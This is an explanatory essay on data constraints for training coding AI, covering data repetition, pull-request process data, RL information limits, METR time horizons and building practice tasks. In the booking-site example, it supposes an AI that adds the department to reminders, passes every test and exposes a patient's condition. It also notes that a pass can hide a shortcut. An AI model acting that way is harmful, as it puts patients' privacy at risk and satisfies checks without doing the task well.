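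Developers can get more out of a fixed stock of data by training on it several times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and on up to 900 billion tokens, to find out how quickly repetition stops helping. With the same computing power, four passes through a dataset gave almost the same loss as a single pass through a dataset four times as large. After that, each further pass helped noticeably less, and eventually more passes added nothing.

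They summarised the results in a formula for the number of fresh tokens that would be as useful as the repeated ones:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of extra passes after the first. R\* is a constant, fitted at about 15.4, that sets how quickly repetition loses value. The first extra pass is worth almost as much as new data, and each later pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. By the sixteenth pass, the repeated data is worth less than 40% as much as new data.

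As R grows without limit, the last part of the formula approaches 1 and D′ approaches U × (1 + R\*), or 16.4 times the distinct data. For the 4.9 trillion tokens in The Stack, this gives:

- 4 passes: worth about 18 trillion fresh tokens
- 10 passes: 38 trillion
- 40 passes: 74 trillion
- unlimited passes: 80 trillion

The three estimates of demand at 10²⁶ operations are 18 trillion, 50 trillion and 186 trillion tokens. Four passes over the data would cover the lowest estimate and about 15 would cover the middle one, but no number of passes would reach the highest.

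### How much a shortage would cost

Comparing token counts alone understates the drawback of repetition, because a repeated token takes as much computing power to process as a new one. With a fixed computing budget, more passes over the data mean a smaller model. Putting the repeated tokens into Luo and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the best balance between passes and model size. Every row of the table assumes a budget of 10²⁶ operations. The first three rows use only the 4.9 trillion tokens in The Stack, and the last assumes as much new code as is optimal under the formula. The final column gives the share of the budget that would reach the same loss with unlimited new code.

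| Passes | Parameters | Worth in fresh tokens | Predicted loss | Share of budget needed with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 trillion | 4.9 trillion | 0.2322 | 3% |
| 4 | 850 billion | 18 trillion | 0.2286 | 19% |
| 19 | 180 billion | 57 trillion | 0.2271 | 46% |
| 1, all fresh code | 89 billion | 186 trillion | 0.2261 | 100% |

The best choice is about 19 passes over the code. The shortage of code would then waste a little over half of the computing power, compared with 97% for a single pass.

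The table may understate the effect of the shortage because it ignores Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that extra parameters also lose value when a model is very large for the amount of distinct data it has. If their estimate of that effect applied to code, about 30 passes would be best, the loss would be about 0.228, and the shortage would waste nearly four-fifths of the budget. Both these figures and the table's rely on the highest demand estimate, which is a long extrapolation from small models.

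So a developer with this much computing power could plausibly run short of public code and waste some of that power as a result, but progress would be far from stopping. For ordinary text, Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if the stock of data stopped growing, developers could still make models larger and gain up to the equivalent of a hundredfold increase in computing power before progress levelled off. The calculation accounts only for the quantity of data, not its quality or coverage.

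The constant of 15.4 may be different for code, because Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it to models trained on English web text. If Luo and colleagues are right that most new files repeat familiar patterns, a model already sees those patterns many times in one pass through The Stack, and a second pass might help less than it would for text.

The constant also depends on how developers train the model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to get the most from a fixed dataset when computing power is unlimited. With ordinary settings, adding passes and parameters eventually made models worse, because they began to memorise their training data. In Muennighoff's formula, by contrast, an extra pass can be useless but never harmful. Kim and colleagues largely solved the problem by using about 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that keeps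 pulling the parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. They gained more by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Running several models takes more computing power, but they were able to train a single model, an eighth of the size, to imitate the group and keep 83% of the benefit.

Diffusion models may be able to reuse data for even longer than ordinary language models. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary models, which always predict the next token, with diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. When computing power was plentiful and data was scarce, the diffusion models made better use of repeated text.

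Kim and colleagues estimated that all their methods combined could match the best ordinary training with about a fifth of the data. Their fits predict that this advantage persists as datasets grow, but they worked with only 200 million tokens, and The Stack is almost 25,000 times as large, so the result may not carry over. If it did, The Stack's 4.9 trillion tokens of code would be as useful as about 25 trillion with ordinary training. Developers would gain about as much by adding all 20 trillion tokens of private code in Educating Silicon's estimate.

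## What code repositories leave out about programmers' work

Training on private code, or on the same code again, would give a model more finished programs to learn from, but it would not show how people made them. In 2018, when AI could not yet write working programs, Alexandru and Gall of the University of Zurich proposed filling this gap by watching programmers at work. In *Of Cyborg Developers and Big Brother Programming AI*, they assumed that an AI able to observe everything programmers do "for long enough will eventually be able to imitate their work".

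Alexandru and Gall imagined software, built into programmers' ordinary tools, that would record every keystroke and every application and website they used. Millions of people use the same programming languages, so dozens have probably solved any given problem before. The software could compare their recordings to separate the useful steps from the distractions. It could also learn from errors users reported later which solutions had gone wrong. The two researchers thought software engineering was unusually well suited to this approach, because most of the work already happens on a computer.

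They also noted that monitoring employees raises legal and ethical problems, and that the recordings are hard to interpret because programmers switch between tasks and stop to chat. They found it hard to imagine such an AI inventing an app for a new problem, because it would learn from old solutions. Their own neural network, trained on Java code, wrote programs that did not compile and often reproduced the text of a common software licence.

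Today's models write far better code, but the assumption still has two weak points. A recording of keystrokes shows what a programmer did but not why. And "long enough" could mean a month or ten thousand years, depending on the AI's sample efficiency.

### From a request to a merged change

Suppose the manager of the clinic writes to the company that runs its booking site to say that too many patients are missing appointments and to ask whether the site could help. An engineer phones the manager and suggests text-message reminders. The manager mentions in passing that some patients share a phone with their family, so the reminders must not name the department the patient is visiting.

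The engineer spends a morning reading the wrong part of the code, then tries sending reminders directly from the booking page. That design would send patients two messages whenever the server restarted, so the engineer starts again with a different one. A colleague reviews the new version and asks what happens on public holidays. They settle the question in a chat, and the engineer adds a test. The change goes into the main code with the message "Add appointment reminders". A year later the clinic wants reminders in a second language, and the team regrets having scattered the wording across four files.

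| Stage | What the public record might contain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A one-line issue: "Send reminders" | The manager's complaint, the phone call, the alternatives |
| Finding the right code | Nothing | The engineer's searches and wrong turns |
| First attempt | Usually nothing | The duplicate messages and how the engineer found the cause |
| Final version | Code, tests and a commit message | The reason the text doesn't name the department |
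| Review | Any comments made on GitHub | The chat about public holidays |
| A year later | The code that moves the wording into one file | The team's regret, and the link to the original decision |

This is a shortage of coverage, but some of the missing material hardly matters, such as the morning the engineer spent in the wrong files, which a model doesn't need to copy. The conversation about shared phones matters a great deal. Without it, an AI could later add the department to the reminders to make them more informative, pass every test, and still expose a patient's medical problem to their family.

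### Rebuilding the work from pull requests

"Process data" is researchers' term for records of how people or agents did a piece of work. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of AI systems that fix reported faults, treats process data as a separate kind of training data. One of the survey's examples is CWM, a model trained on logs of Python programs running and of agents working in repositories.

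Pull requests are the largest public source. A pull request can connect a reported problem to the code that solved it and to the reviewers' comments. Model developers already use this material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes training data made from GitHub issues, pull requests and commit histories. But much of it is poor. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026), researchers started with 16.4 million pull requests and kept less than a fifth of the data. They also added users' original bug reports, because a developer's summary is often brief and written by someone who already knows the solution.

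*daVinci-Dev* (January 2026) tries to recover the order of the work. For each accepted pull request, the researchers put together the reported problem, the list of files the programmer changed, the contents of those files beforehand, and the edits in order. A language model wrote a summary and expanded uninformative commit messages such as "fix". The result reads as if someone had studied the problem, found the right files, read them and edited them. The researchers made 68.6 billion tokens of this data, with 26.7 billion from 4 million pull requests in popular repositories and 41.9 billion from 6 million pull requests in Python projects.

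But they identified the relevant files from the finished change. A record rebuilt this way would show the clinic's engineer going straight to the right files. It would include the duplicate messages only if the engineer had saved the failed design as a commit.

To supply some of the missing trial and error, the researchers also had an AI agent attempt tasks in working copies of repositories, where it could run the tests and see the errors. They collected about 74,000 trajectories (step-by-step records of single attempts), totaling 3.1 billion tokens. Three-quarters of the attempts failed, and the researchers kept the failures because they show realistic debugging.

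They tested the data on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues that a model has to fix. They trained each model on the rebuilt pull requests after pretraining, then trained it to imitate agents' trajectories. The table shows the share of issues solved with and without the rebuilt pull requests.

| Model size | Trajectories in the last stage | Without rebuilt pull requests | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
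| 32 billion parameters | 0.11 billion tokens | 34.8% | 39.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 0.7 billion tokens | 53.0% | 54.1% |
| 72 billion parameters | 0.11 billion tokens | 38.0% | 46.4% |
| 72 billion parameters | 0.7 billion tokens | 56.6% | 58.2% |

The rebuilt records helped most when real trajectories were scarce. For the larger model, switching to the bigger set of trajectories raised the score by 18.6 points, while adding 68.6 billion tokens of rebuilt pull requests to the smaller set raised it by 8.4. The comparison is imperfect because different AI models produced the two sets of trajectories, but a small amount of data from real attempts seems to help as much as a much larger amount of rebuilt data.

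Much more data could be collected, since the researchers estimate that public repositories contain about 300 million pull requests, many times the number they used. But each SWE-Bench Verified task begins with a written description of the problem and ends with tests, so a higher score is weak evidence that a model has learned to find out what a clinic wants.

### Buying and recording the work

Companies can also pay experts to demonstrate a task. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. An engineer could demonstrate software work in the same way and explain each decision, which would supply reasons that no repository contains. But the engineer has to stop other work, and a one-day demonstration cannot include a year of maintenance.

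In April 2026 Meta began moving "strong" software engineers into a new Applied AI team to improve its models' coding, according to a Reuters report published in Khaleej Times, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). By June the unit had 6,500 people. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that engineers were angry at being drafted to label data and that the chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious".

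Recording people during their normal work takes less of their time. Meta tried this too, with a programme similar to the one Alexandru and Gall had imagined. It captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots from the work computers of employees in the United States. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 employees signed a petition against it. They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that it would train their replacements. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. It then suspended the programme after an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. The programme was still suspended two months later, and Meta has said that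 taking part would be optional if it returned.

Alexandru and Gall had expected privacy to be a temporary obstacle. They cited a study of several hundred people using a tool that recorded keystrokes and mouse movements to judge how busy each person was. Eighty percent of those questioned planned to keep using it. But those people got something useful in return, while Meta's employees were helping to build systems that might take their jobs.

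Meta's programme would have been a poor test of the Zurich idea even if it had continued, because its aim was to teach AI models to use menus and keyboard shortcuts. The internal announcement described the models as already excellent at coding. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings.

Coding tools are a less intrusive source of data. When a programmer works with an agent, the tool can log the request, every step the agent takes, and every correction the programmer makes. Agents now draft so many pull requests that these logs could supply a lot of data. The corrections are especially useful because they show where the agent's judgement fell short. Meta's chief technology officer wanted the company's agents to notice where employees "felt the need to intervene" and do better next time.

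*Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) describes a way to train on such corrections. After someone rejects a website that an AI has built, other agents repair it using the feedback. The researchers match each repaired line to the step that originally produced it and rewrite that step, so the new trajectory shows the model building the better website from the start. Training on this trajectory teaches the model to produce the preferred result, but the trajectory no longer shows the mistake or how it was fixed.

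The main obstacle to training AI on records of programmers' work is contractual. Forethought observes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. A bank's programmers may therefore correct an agent thousands of times a day without improving the next model.

Some companies sell their records when they close. SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, has launched a marketplace called Asset Hub where those startups can license their source code, documents, emails and messages from Slack, a workplace chat service. Gizmodo reports that AI developers use such data to build simulated workplaces in which agents can practise. SimpleClosure's chief executive described the interest from AI companies as "insane", according to beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*. The firm removes personal information before a sale. These archives could contain both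 the reminder code and the chat about public holidays, but they would come disproportionately from failed businesses and would lack phone conversations.

Companies still in business have more reason to refuse. Forethought points out that their data may be what sets them apart from competitors, who could benefit from any AI trained on it. An AI developer might offer more than the company could earn by keeping the data private, or agree to train a model that only that company can use. An exclusive model would help automate that company's work but would not add to the data for general models. Other firms' rules can also limit access to the data. McLaughlin and Palazzolo report in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* that Slack stopped outside software firms from searching or storing messages, even with its customers' permission.

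### What 333 years of recordings would teach

If people did cooperate, they could produce a lot of experience quickly. Forethought proposes that 1,000 people in each job record their work for four months. That would produce about 333 years of experience per job, or roughly 670,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year.

Forethought is considering a future AI that learns at least as efficiently as a person. People become engineers in a few years, so 333 years would be far more than enough for such an AI in most respects.

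For a model with today's sample efficiency, the value of the recordings would depend on how often each skill appeared in them. If every engineer had about 85 working days in the four months, the recordings would contain approximately:

- 85,000 examples of something an engineer does every day, such as tracing the cause of a failed test
- 4,000 examples of something that happens once a month, such as planning a new feature with a customer
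- 333 examples of something that happens once a year, such as redesigning a system that has grown too complicated

Models seem able to learn the everyday skills. In the daVinci-Dev experiments, a pretrained model with 72 billion parameters solved 56.6% of the test issues after training on about 18,500 successful trajectories. Human recordings would be harder to use, because someone would have to turn screen activity into steps that a model can imitate and work out which attempts went well, but 85,000 examples would leave some margin for these difficulties.

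The yearly redesigns would be harder to learn from, because no two would be alike and 333 is a small number of examples for today's methods to draw general principles from. Forethought notes that current models learned about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of articles, answers and programs. A person, by contrast, can learn a lot about redesigning systems from three or four projects.

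Even an AI that learned like a person would have trouble with decisions whose consequences take years to appear. Recording a thousand people for four months each would produce 333 years of recordings, but none would include both the decision to scatter the reminder text across four files and the regret a year later. Recruiting another thousand people would not help, although linking the recordings to older code and messages might.

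### Inferring or rediscovering the missing steps

Models may not need a record of every step. They could infer some steps from the finished program and discover others through practice.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the first possibility in *Understanding by Reconstruction*. They gave a language model about 300,000 finished repositories and had it write an imaginary history of each one, with a plan, an order for creating the files, and the reasoning behind each file. To keep the histories realistic, they inserted the real code wherever the imaginary programmer read or wrote a file. They also had the model propose alternative reasoning and kept whichever version made the real code easier to predict.

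They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters further on either these histories or the original code, using the same number of tokens. The histories raised its score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, from 34.8% to 37.2%, a gain of four exercises. On a test of skills that agents need, the best version scored 30.1%, compared with 29.0% for the model trained on the original code. The gains are small, but they required no new data from people.

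Inference works when the finished program contains enough clues. If one file uses a function from another, a model can work out that the programmer needed to know about that function first. The reminder code contains no such clue about shared phones. A model might guess that the engineer left out the department to keep the message short. That explanation could make the code just as predictable as the true one, so Zeng and colleagues' method could not identify the right one. They also inserted the final code into each history, so the imaginary programmers got every file right the first time, which teaches a model little about debugging.

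A model's practice can supply records of debugging and of some earlier stages of programming. In *MindForge* (2026), researchers had a capable model recreate command-line programs without access to their source code, then trained a smaller model on its trajectories. Of the 1,001 trajectories, 99.1% included exploring what the program was supposed to do and 87.1% included design work, both of which are absent from data limited to bug fixes. An automatic classifier checked whether each activity occurred, so the percentages don't measure how well the model did it.

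Practice works best when a computer can provide the missing information. An agent could discover the duplicate reminders by restarting a test server, which would probably cost less than recording an engineer doing the same. Exploring a program is also easier than questioning a customer, because the agent can try things as many times as it needs. But experimenting with the booking site wouldn't reveal that patients share phones. The agent would have to ask the clinic, and to learn which questions to ask, it would need practice with people, or with convincing simulations of people who leave important things unsaid.

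## Why longer tasks may need more data

A model learns slowly from practice when the result of each attempt takes a long time to arrive. An agent that repairs a failing test can rerun it within seconds, but one that decides where to store the wording of a clinic's reminders may have to wait a year to learn whether it chose well. If both skills take the same number of lessons to learn, software design requires far more experience than bug fixing.

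### Cotra's formula

The most formal version of this argument is in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, a draft that runs to more than 200 pages by Epoch AI's account. The foundation Open Philanthropy had asked Cotra when human-level AI would arrive, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts. To answer, she estimated how much computing power it would take to train such an AI:

C = F × H × K × P^α

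- C is the total number of operations in training.
- F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the amount of experience a person would take in during one second.
- H is the "effective horizon length": how many subjective seconds of experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.
- P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of samples the model needs. K and α are constants. Cotra took α to be about 0.8, so a model ten times as large needs about 6.3 times as many samples.

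Pretraining has a very short horizon, because each prediction can be checked immediately against the next token. If each sample takes an hour instead of a second, the training cost rises by a factor of 3,600, so a $1,000 run would cost $3.6 million. If each sample takes a 40-hour working week, the factor is 144,000 and the same run would cost $144 million. The amount of experience the model needs rises by the same factors, so the argument applies to data as well as money.

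Cotra did not know what H would be for an AI that could transform the economy, so she considered three cases.

| Case | Range of H | Middle of the range | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 15% |

The rest of the weight went to other methods, such as estimating how much computation evolution had used, and to the possibility that all of these estimates were too low.

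H can be much shorter than the project. A team may spend a year on the clinic's booking site, but if tests catch most mistakes within a minute, a model can learn to avoid them from one-minute samples. Only the lessons that take a year to appear, such as the drawbacks of scattering text across four files, have a horizon of a year. The formula also assumes the number of samples stays the same as H grows. A model that had already learned most of what it needed from short samples might need very few long ones.

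Cotra has since come to see short-horizon training as more plausible. She had thought a model might need long samples to become good at learning new skills, but in a 2022 update she wrote that AI might be able to automate research without this ability. This change was one of several reasons she brought her median date for transformative AI forward from about 2050 to about 2040.

The report also underestimated how fast "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would grow, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Faster growth makes a long horizon less of an obstacle. Increasing effective compute by a factor of 144,000 takes almost 11 years if it triples every year, but just over five if it grows tenfold every year.

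In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra suggests a reason why the horizon might stop growing. One person has to hold all of a one-hour debugging task in mind, but a team can usually divide a month-long project into parts and write down how they fit together. If every large project were a set of shorter tasks, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project might itself take two months.

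### One bit per attempt

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, and Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument about reinforcement learning in 2025. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a task with probability p, and the verifier reports only "pass" or "fail", one attempt provides on average at most

I(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

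bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 50%.

Suppose a model passes 2% of the time. A pass provides 5.64 bits of information because it is rare, but a failure is expected and provides only 0.03 bits. The average is 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 0.14 bits per attempt. The model therefore needs about seven attempts to get as much information as one attempt would give at a 50% pass rate. Patel's article for the Dwarkesh Podcast compares this with showing the model the right answer. For a one-token answer, that would provide 5.64 bits every time, or 40 times as much.

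In reinforcement learning, longer tasks require a model to generate more tokens for each bit of information it gains. Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a model gains at most about 3 bits from each token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model might write 10,000 tokens to solve a hard mathematics problem, or a million to complete a software task that takes a person an hour and a half, and get one bit at the end. A million attempts with a 50% pass rate would provide at most a million bits, which by Ord's estimate a model could get from about 330,000 tokens of ordinary text.

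This is mainly a limit on computing power, because a model can attempt the same task many times and nobody has to build a new task for each bit of information. It becomes a shortage of data when the model almost never passes, because the model then needs easier tasks or examples to start from.

### Why reinforcement learning works anyway

Reinforcement learning made models much better at mathematics and programming even though it provides little information per token, so other factors must matter too. Ord and Patel both discuss why it worked.

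One reason is that developers can get more than one bit from an attempt. Suppose the clinic's reminder feature has ten tests, each with an independent 50% chance of passing. Reporting every result would provide up to 10 bits instead of 1. Ord accepts that partial credit can help but doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from a detailed score.

Developers can also score the steps within an attempt. Patel describes using a separate model to credit good early steps even if the final answer is wrong. A "value function" instead predicts the final result partway through, so the attempt doesn't have to be finished. Either method would shorten Cotra's horizon. But the Chinese company DeepSeek reported difficulty with such methods when it built its R1 model, and a scorer that rates good design incorrectly will train a model to design badly.

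The bits from a pass or fail may also be worth more than those from pretraining, because they concern what the developer wants. Most of the information in pretraining concerns details such as the exact wording of a comment on a discussion board, which Ord gives as an example of text with very limited value. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that replies to both writers, makes this difference in value its main explanation. It notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, token by token, provides many more bits than rewarding it for success, but works less well in practice. The post is speculative by its own description, but this comparison is good evidence that counting bits is a poor way to predict progress.

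Finally, a pretrained model may need only a few bits of information from practice. Twenty bits are enough to pick one option out of a million. A model that was trained on thousands of discussions of duplicate messages has already learned several ways to prevent them, so practice only has to make it more likely to use a good one.

Under this last explanation, part of the data problem remains. If reinforcement learning can change a model only a little, other training must first bring the model close to the desired behavior. According to the blog post, developers do this with "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that uses data resembling the work they want the model to do. For week-long software projects, they would need records of long projects, which public repositories mostly lack.

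Ord expects the shortage of information to limit how broadly models learn more than how deeply, which would explain the narrow gains that Erdil and colleagues found. Patel notes a similar contrast within programming, where models excel at coding competitions but leave foreseeable bugs and organise code badly. A passing result doesn't show whether the model reasoned well or used a shortcut that happened to work.

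### How METR measures task length

If long tasks needed far more data, progress should have slowed as the tasks grew longer. The best-known test of this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time.

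METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. The horizon is measured in human working time, not the agent's, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

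| Model | When METR published the estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on longer tasks than METR had used before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The table gives nearly the same rate, with a 17-fold increase in 15 months from GPT-5 to a 40-hour week.

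Progress has sped up since reinforcement learning became a large part of training. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put growth in time horizons at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing power. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* raised a similar concern. It calculated from OpenAI's results that matching the gain from letting a model think 100 times as long would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, which would soon be impractical. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

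Scaling up reinforcement learning has not produced sudden leaps either. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought in early 2025 that it might bring an eight-hour horizon by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he found that horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

### How far to trust the long measurements

The horizon estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the early version of Mythos Preview.

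The intervals were wide because METR had few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the set from 170 to 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Only five tasks in the set took 16 hours or longer, and METR warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. Small decisions about the analysis also matter more when a model can do nearly every task in the test. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

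The human completion times are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, treating these times in several ways. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used stronger people for harder tasks, which could distort the trend.

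Doubling a task's length may add more difficulty for long tasks than for short ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Recent progress is more impressive by this measure than early progress that looked just as fast.

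The tasks are also less messy than most jobs. They come with full instructions and a verifier, and the people METR timed were as new to each project as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares these people to new employees or freelancers and notes that agents do worse on messier tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this makes a very large difference. Naam compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with figures on real work inside OpenAI, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and inside Google. The extrapolation gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this was 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon inside Google (about 9 minutes). The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when the comparison uses each company's own model. The extrapolation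 came from a general index of benchmark scores instead of METR's tests, and some real requests may have been impossible, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But even a much smaller gap would mean that success on long, well-specified tasks carries over poorly to ordinary work.

METR's November tests also found weaknesses in judgement. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has a quick, automatic check, so these failures fit Cotra's argument if H measures the wait for reliable feedback rather than the length of the work.

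### Long practice or fewer mistakes

Horizons may have grown so quickly because developers trained models on longer and longer tasks. If so, further progress depends on the supply of even longer tasks. Alternatively, models may have become more reliable at short steps, which would let them complete longer tasks without being trained on any.

Small gains in reliability can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each stretch of work that would take a human ten minutes. It has an even chance of getting through 69 of these stretches, or 11.5 hours of work. If the risk falls to 0.25%, it has an even chance of getting through 46 hours, more than a working week. Developers could achieve this with ten-minute exercises if the long task consisted only of ten-minute problems.

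METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that random mistakes at a constant rate don't explain all of its failures on longer tasks. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed all six attempts at about a third, failed all six at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If such mistakes had caused every failure, it should have passed all six attempts on at most 7% of these tasks and failed all six on at most 5%. The model seems to have lacked particular skills that some tasks required, but those skills may not have been specific to long tasks. For example, a model may be unable to do a two-hour task because it doesn't know how to use a required tool, and a short exercise with that tool could solve the problem.

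Patel's *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) argues that recent progress came mostly from broader and better training data, with little sign that models had become more sample-efficient. This supports the view that models needed more data of some kind, but broader data could mean thousands of new kinds of short task as easily as longer tasks.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. A lab would train two copies of a model using the same computing power and the same variety of skills, one only on tasks that take under an hour and the other on a mix that also includes day-long tasks. It would then test both on week-long projects of a kind neither had practised. If they did equally well, developers would not need many long tasks, but if the copy trained on longer tasks did much better, Cotra's horizon would be a real constraint.

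Records of failed attempts would also help distinguish random slips from a lack of long-range judgement. Random slips should occur throughout a project and disappear on some retries. A model that lacks long-range judgement should fail in the same place each time, for example by choosing a design that passes every early test but makes the last third of the work impossible. A lab could also divide long projects among several agents, each working from the previous agent's written notes. If the team succeeded about as often as its members' scores on short tasks predicted, Cotra's suggestion about dividing up large projects would be right for that kind of work. The labs are in the best position to run these tests, but as Ord notes, they usually don't even publish how many tokens their models use in each practice attempt.

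## Building practice tasks for reinforcement learning

Someone has to build the practice tasks, whether models need longer ones or more varied short ones. Each task needs a request, a working copy of some software and a verifier. Developers often start from a pull request that a project has already accepted, because it contains a correct solution and usually a test.

### From a merged change to a practice task

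Suppose the team behind the clinic's booking site has fixed the fault that sent patients two reminders whenever the server restarted. The merged pull request contains the repair and a new test, which restarts a server and counts the messages. A developer can turn this into a practice task and train a model on it in seven steps:

1. Restore the repository to its state before the repair. Keep the repair hidden as a reference solution and set the new test aside.
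2. Install whatever the program needs in order to run, such as a particular version of its programming language. Save the result as a container, a packaged copy that runs the same way on any machine.
3. Write the request. The original report may say only "double texts again", so it may need more detail, but it must not give away the solution.
4. Run the tests on the old code, then again with the repair in place. The new test should fail the first time and pass the second. Tests of other features should pass both times.
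5. Have the model attempt the task many times, starting from a fresh container each time.
6. Run the tests on every attempt and compare the scores.
7. Adjust the model's parameters so that the choices made in the better attempts become more probable and those in the worse attempts less so.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MEnvAgent*, write the main check in step 4 as two conditions:

ε(R, S, T) = 1 and ε(R′, S, T) = 0

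R is the old code, R′ is the repaired code, S is the installed software and T is the test. The function ε is 1 if the test fails and 0 if it passes. If S lacks something the program needs, the test fails on both R and R′. If the test doesn't detect the fault, it passes on both. Either way, the developer knows to discard the task.

AI agents can now do the first four steps. They read a project's installation instructions, try to follow them, and use any error messages to make another attempt. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes automating the writing of the request as well. A model writes it from the repair and the tests, stating the problem, the required behaviour and any names or data formats the solution must use.

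### Why some tasks teach nothing

Steps 6 and 7 depend on differences between attempts. The training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives each attempt an "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the model's other attempts at the same task:

A = (r − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Here r is the attempt's own score. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative.

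DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each question. If four of them pass and score 1, and the rest fail and score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each pass then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the lab learns nothing about which approach works. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, uses a simpler formula that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its advantages are also zero when all the attempts get the same score.

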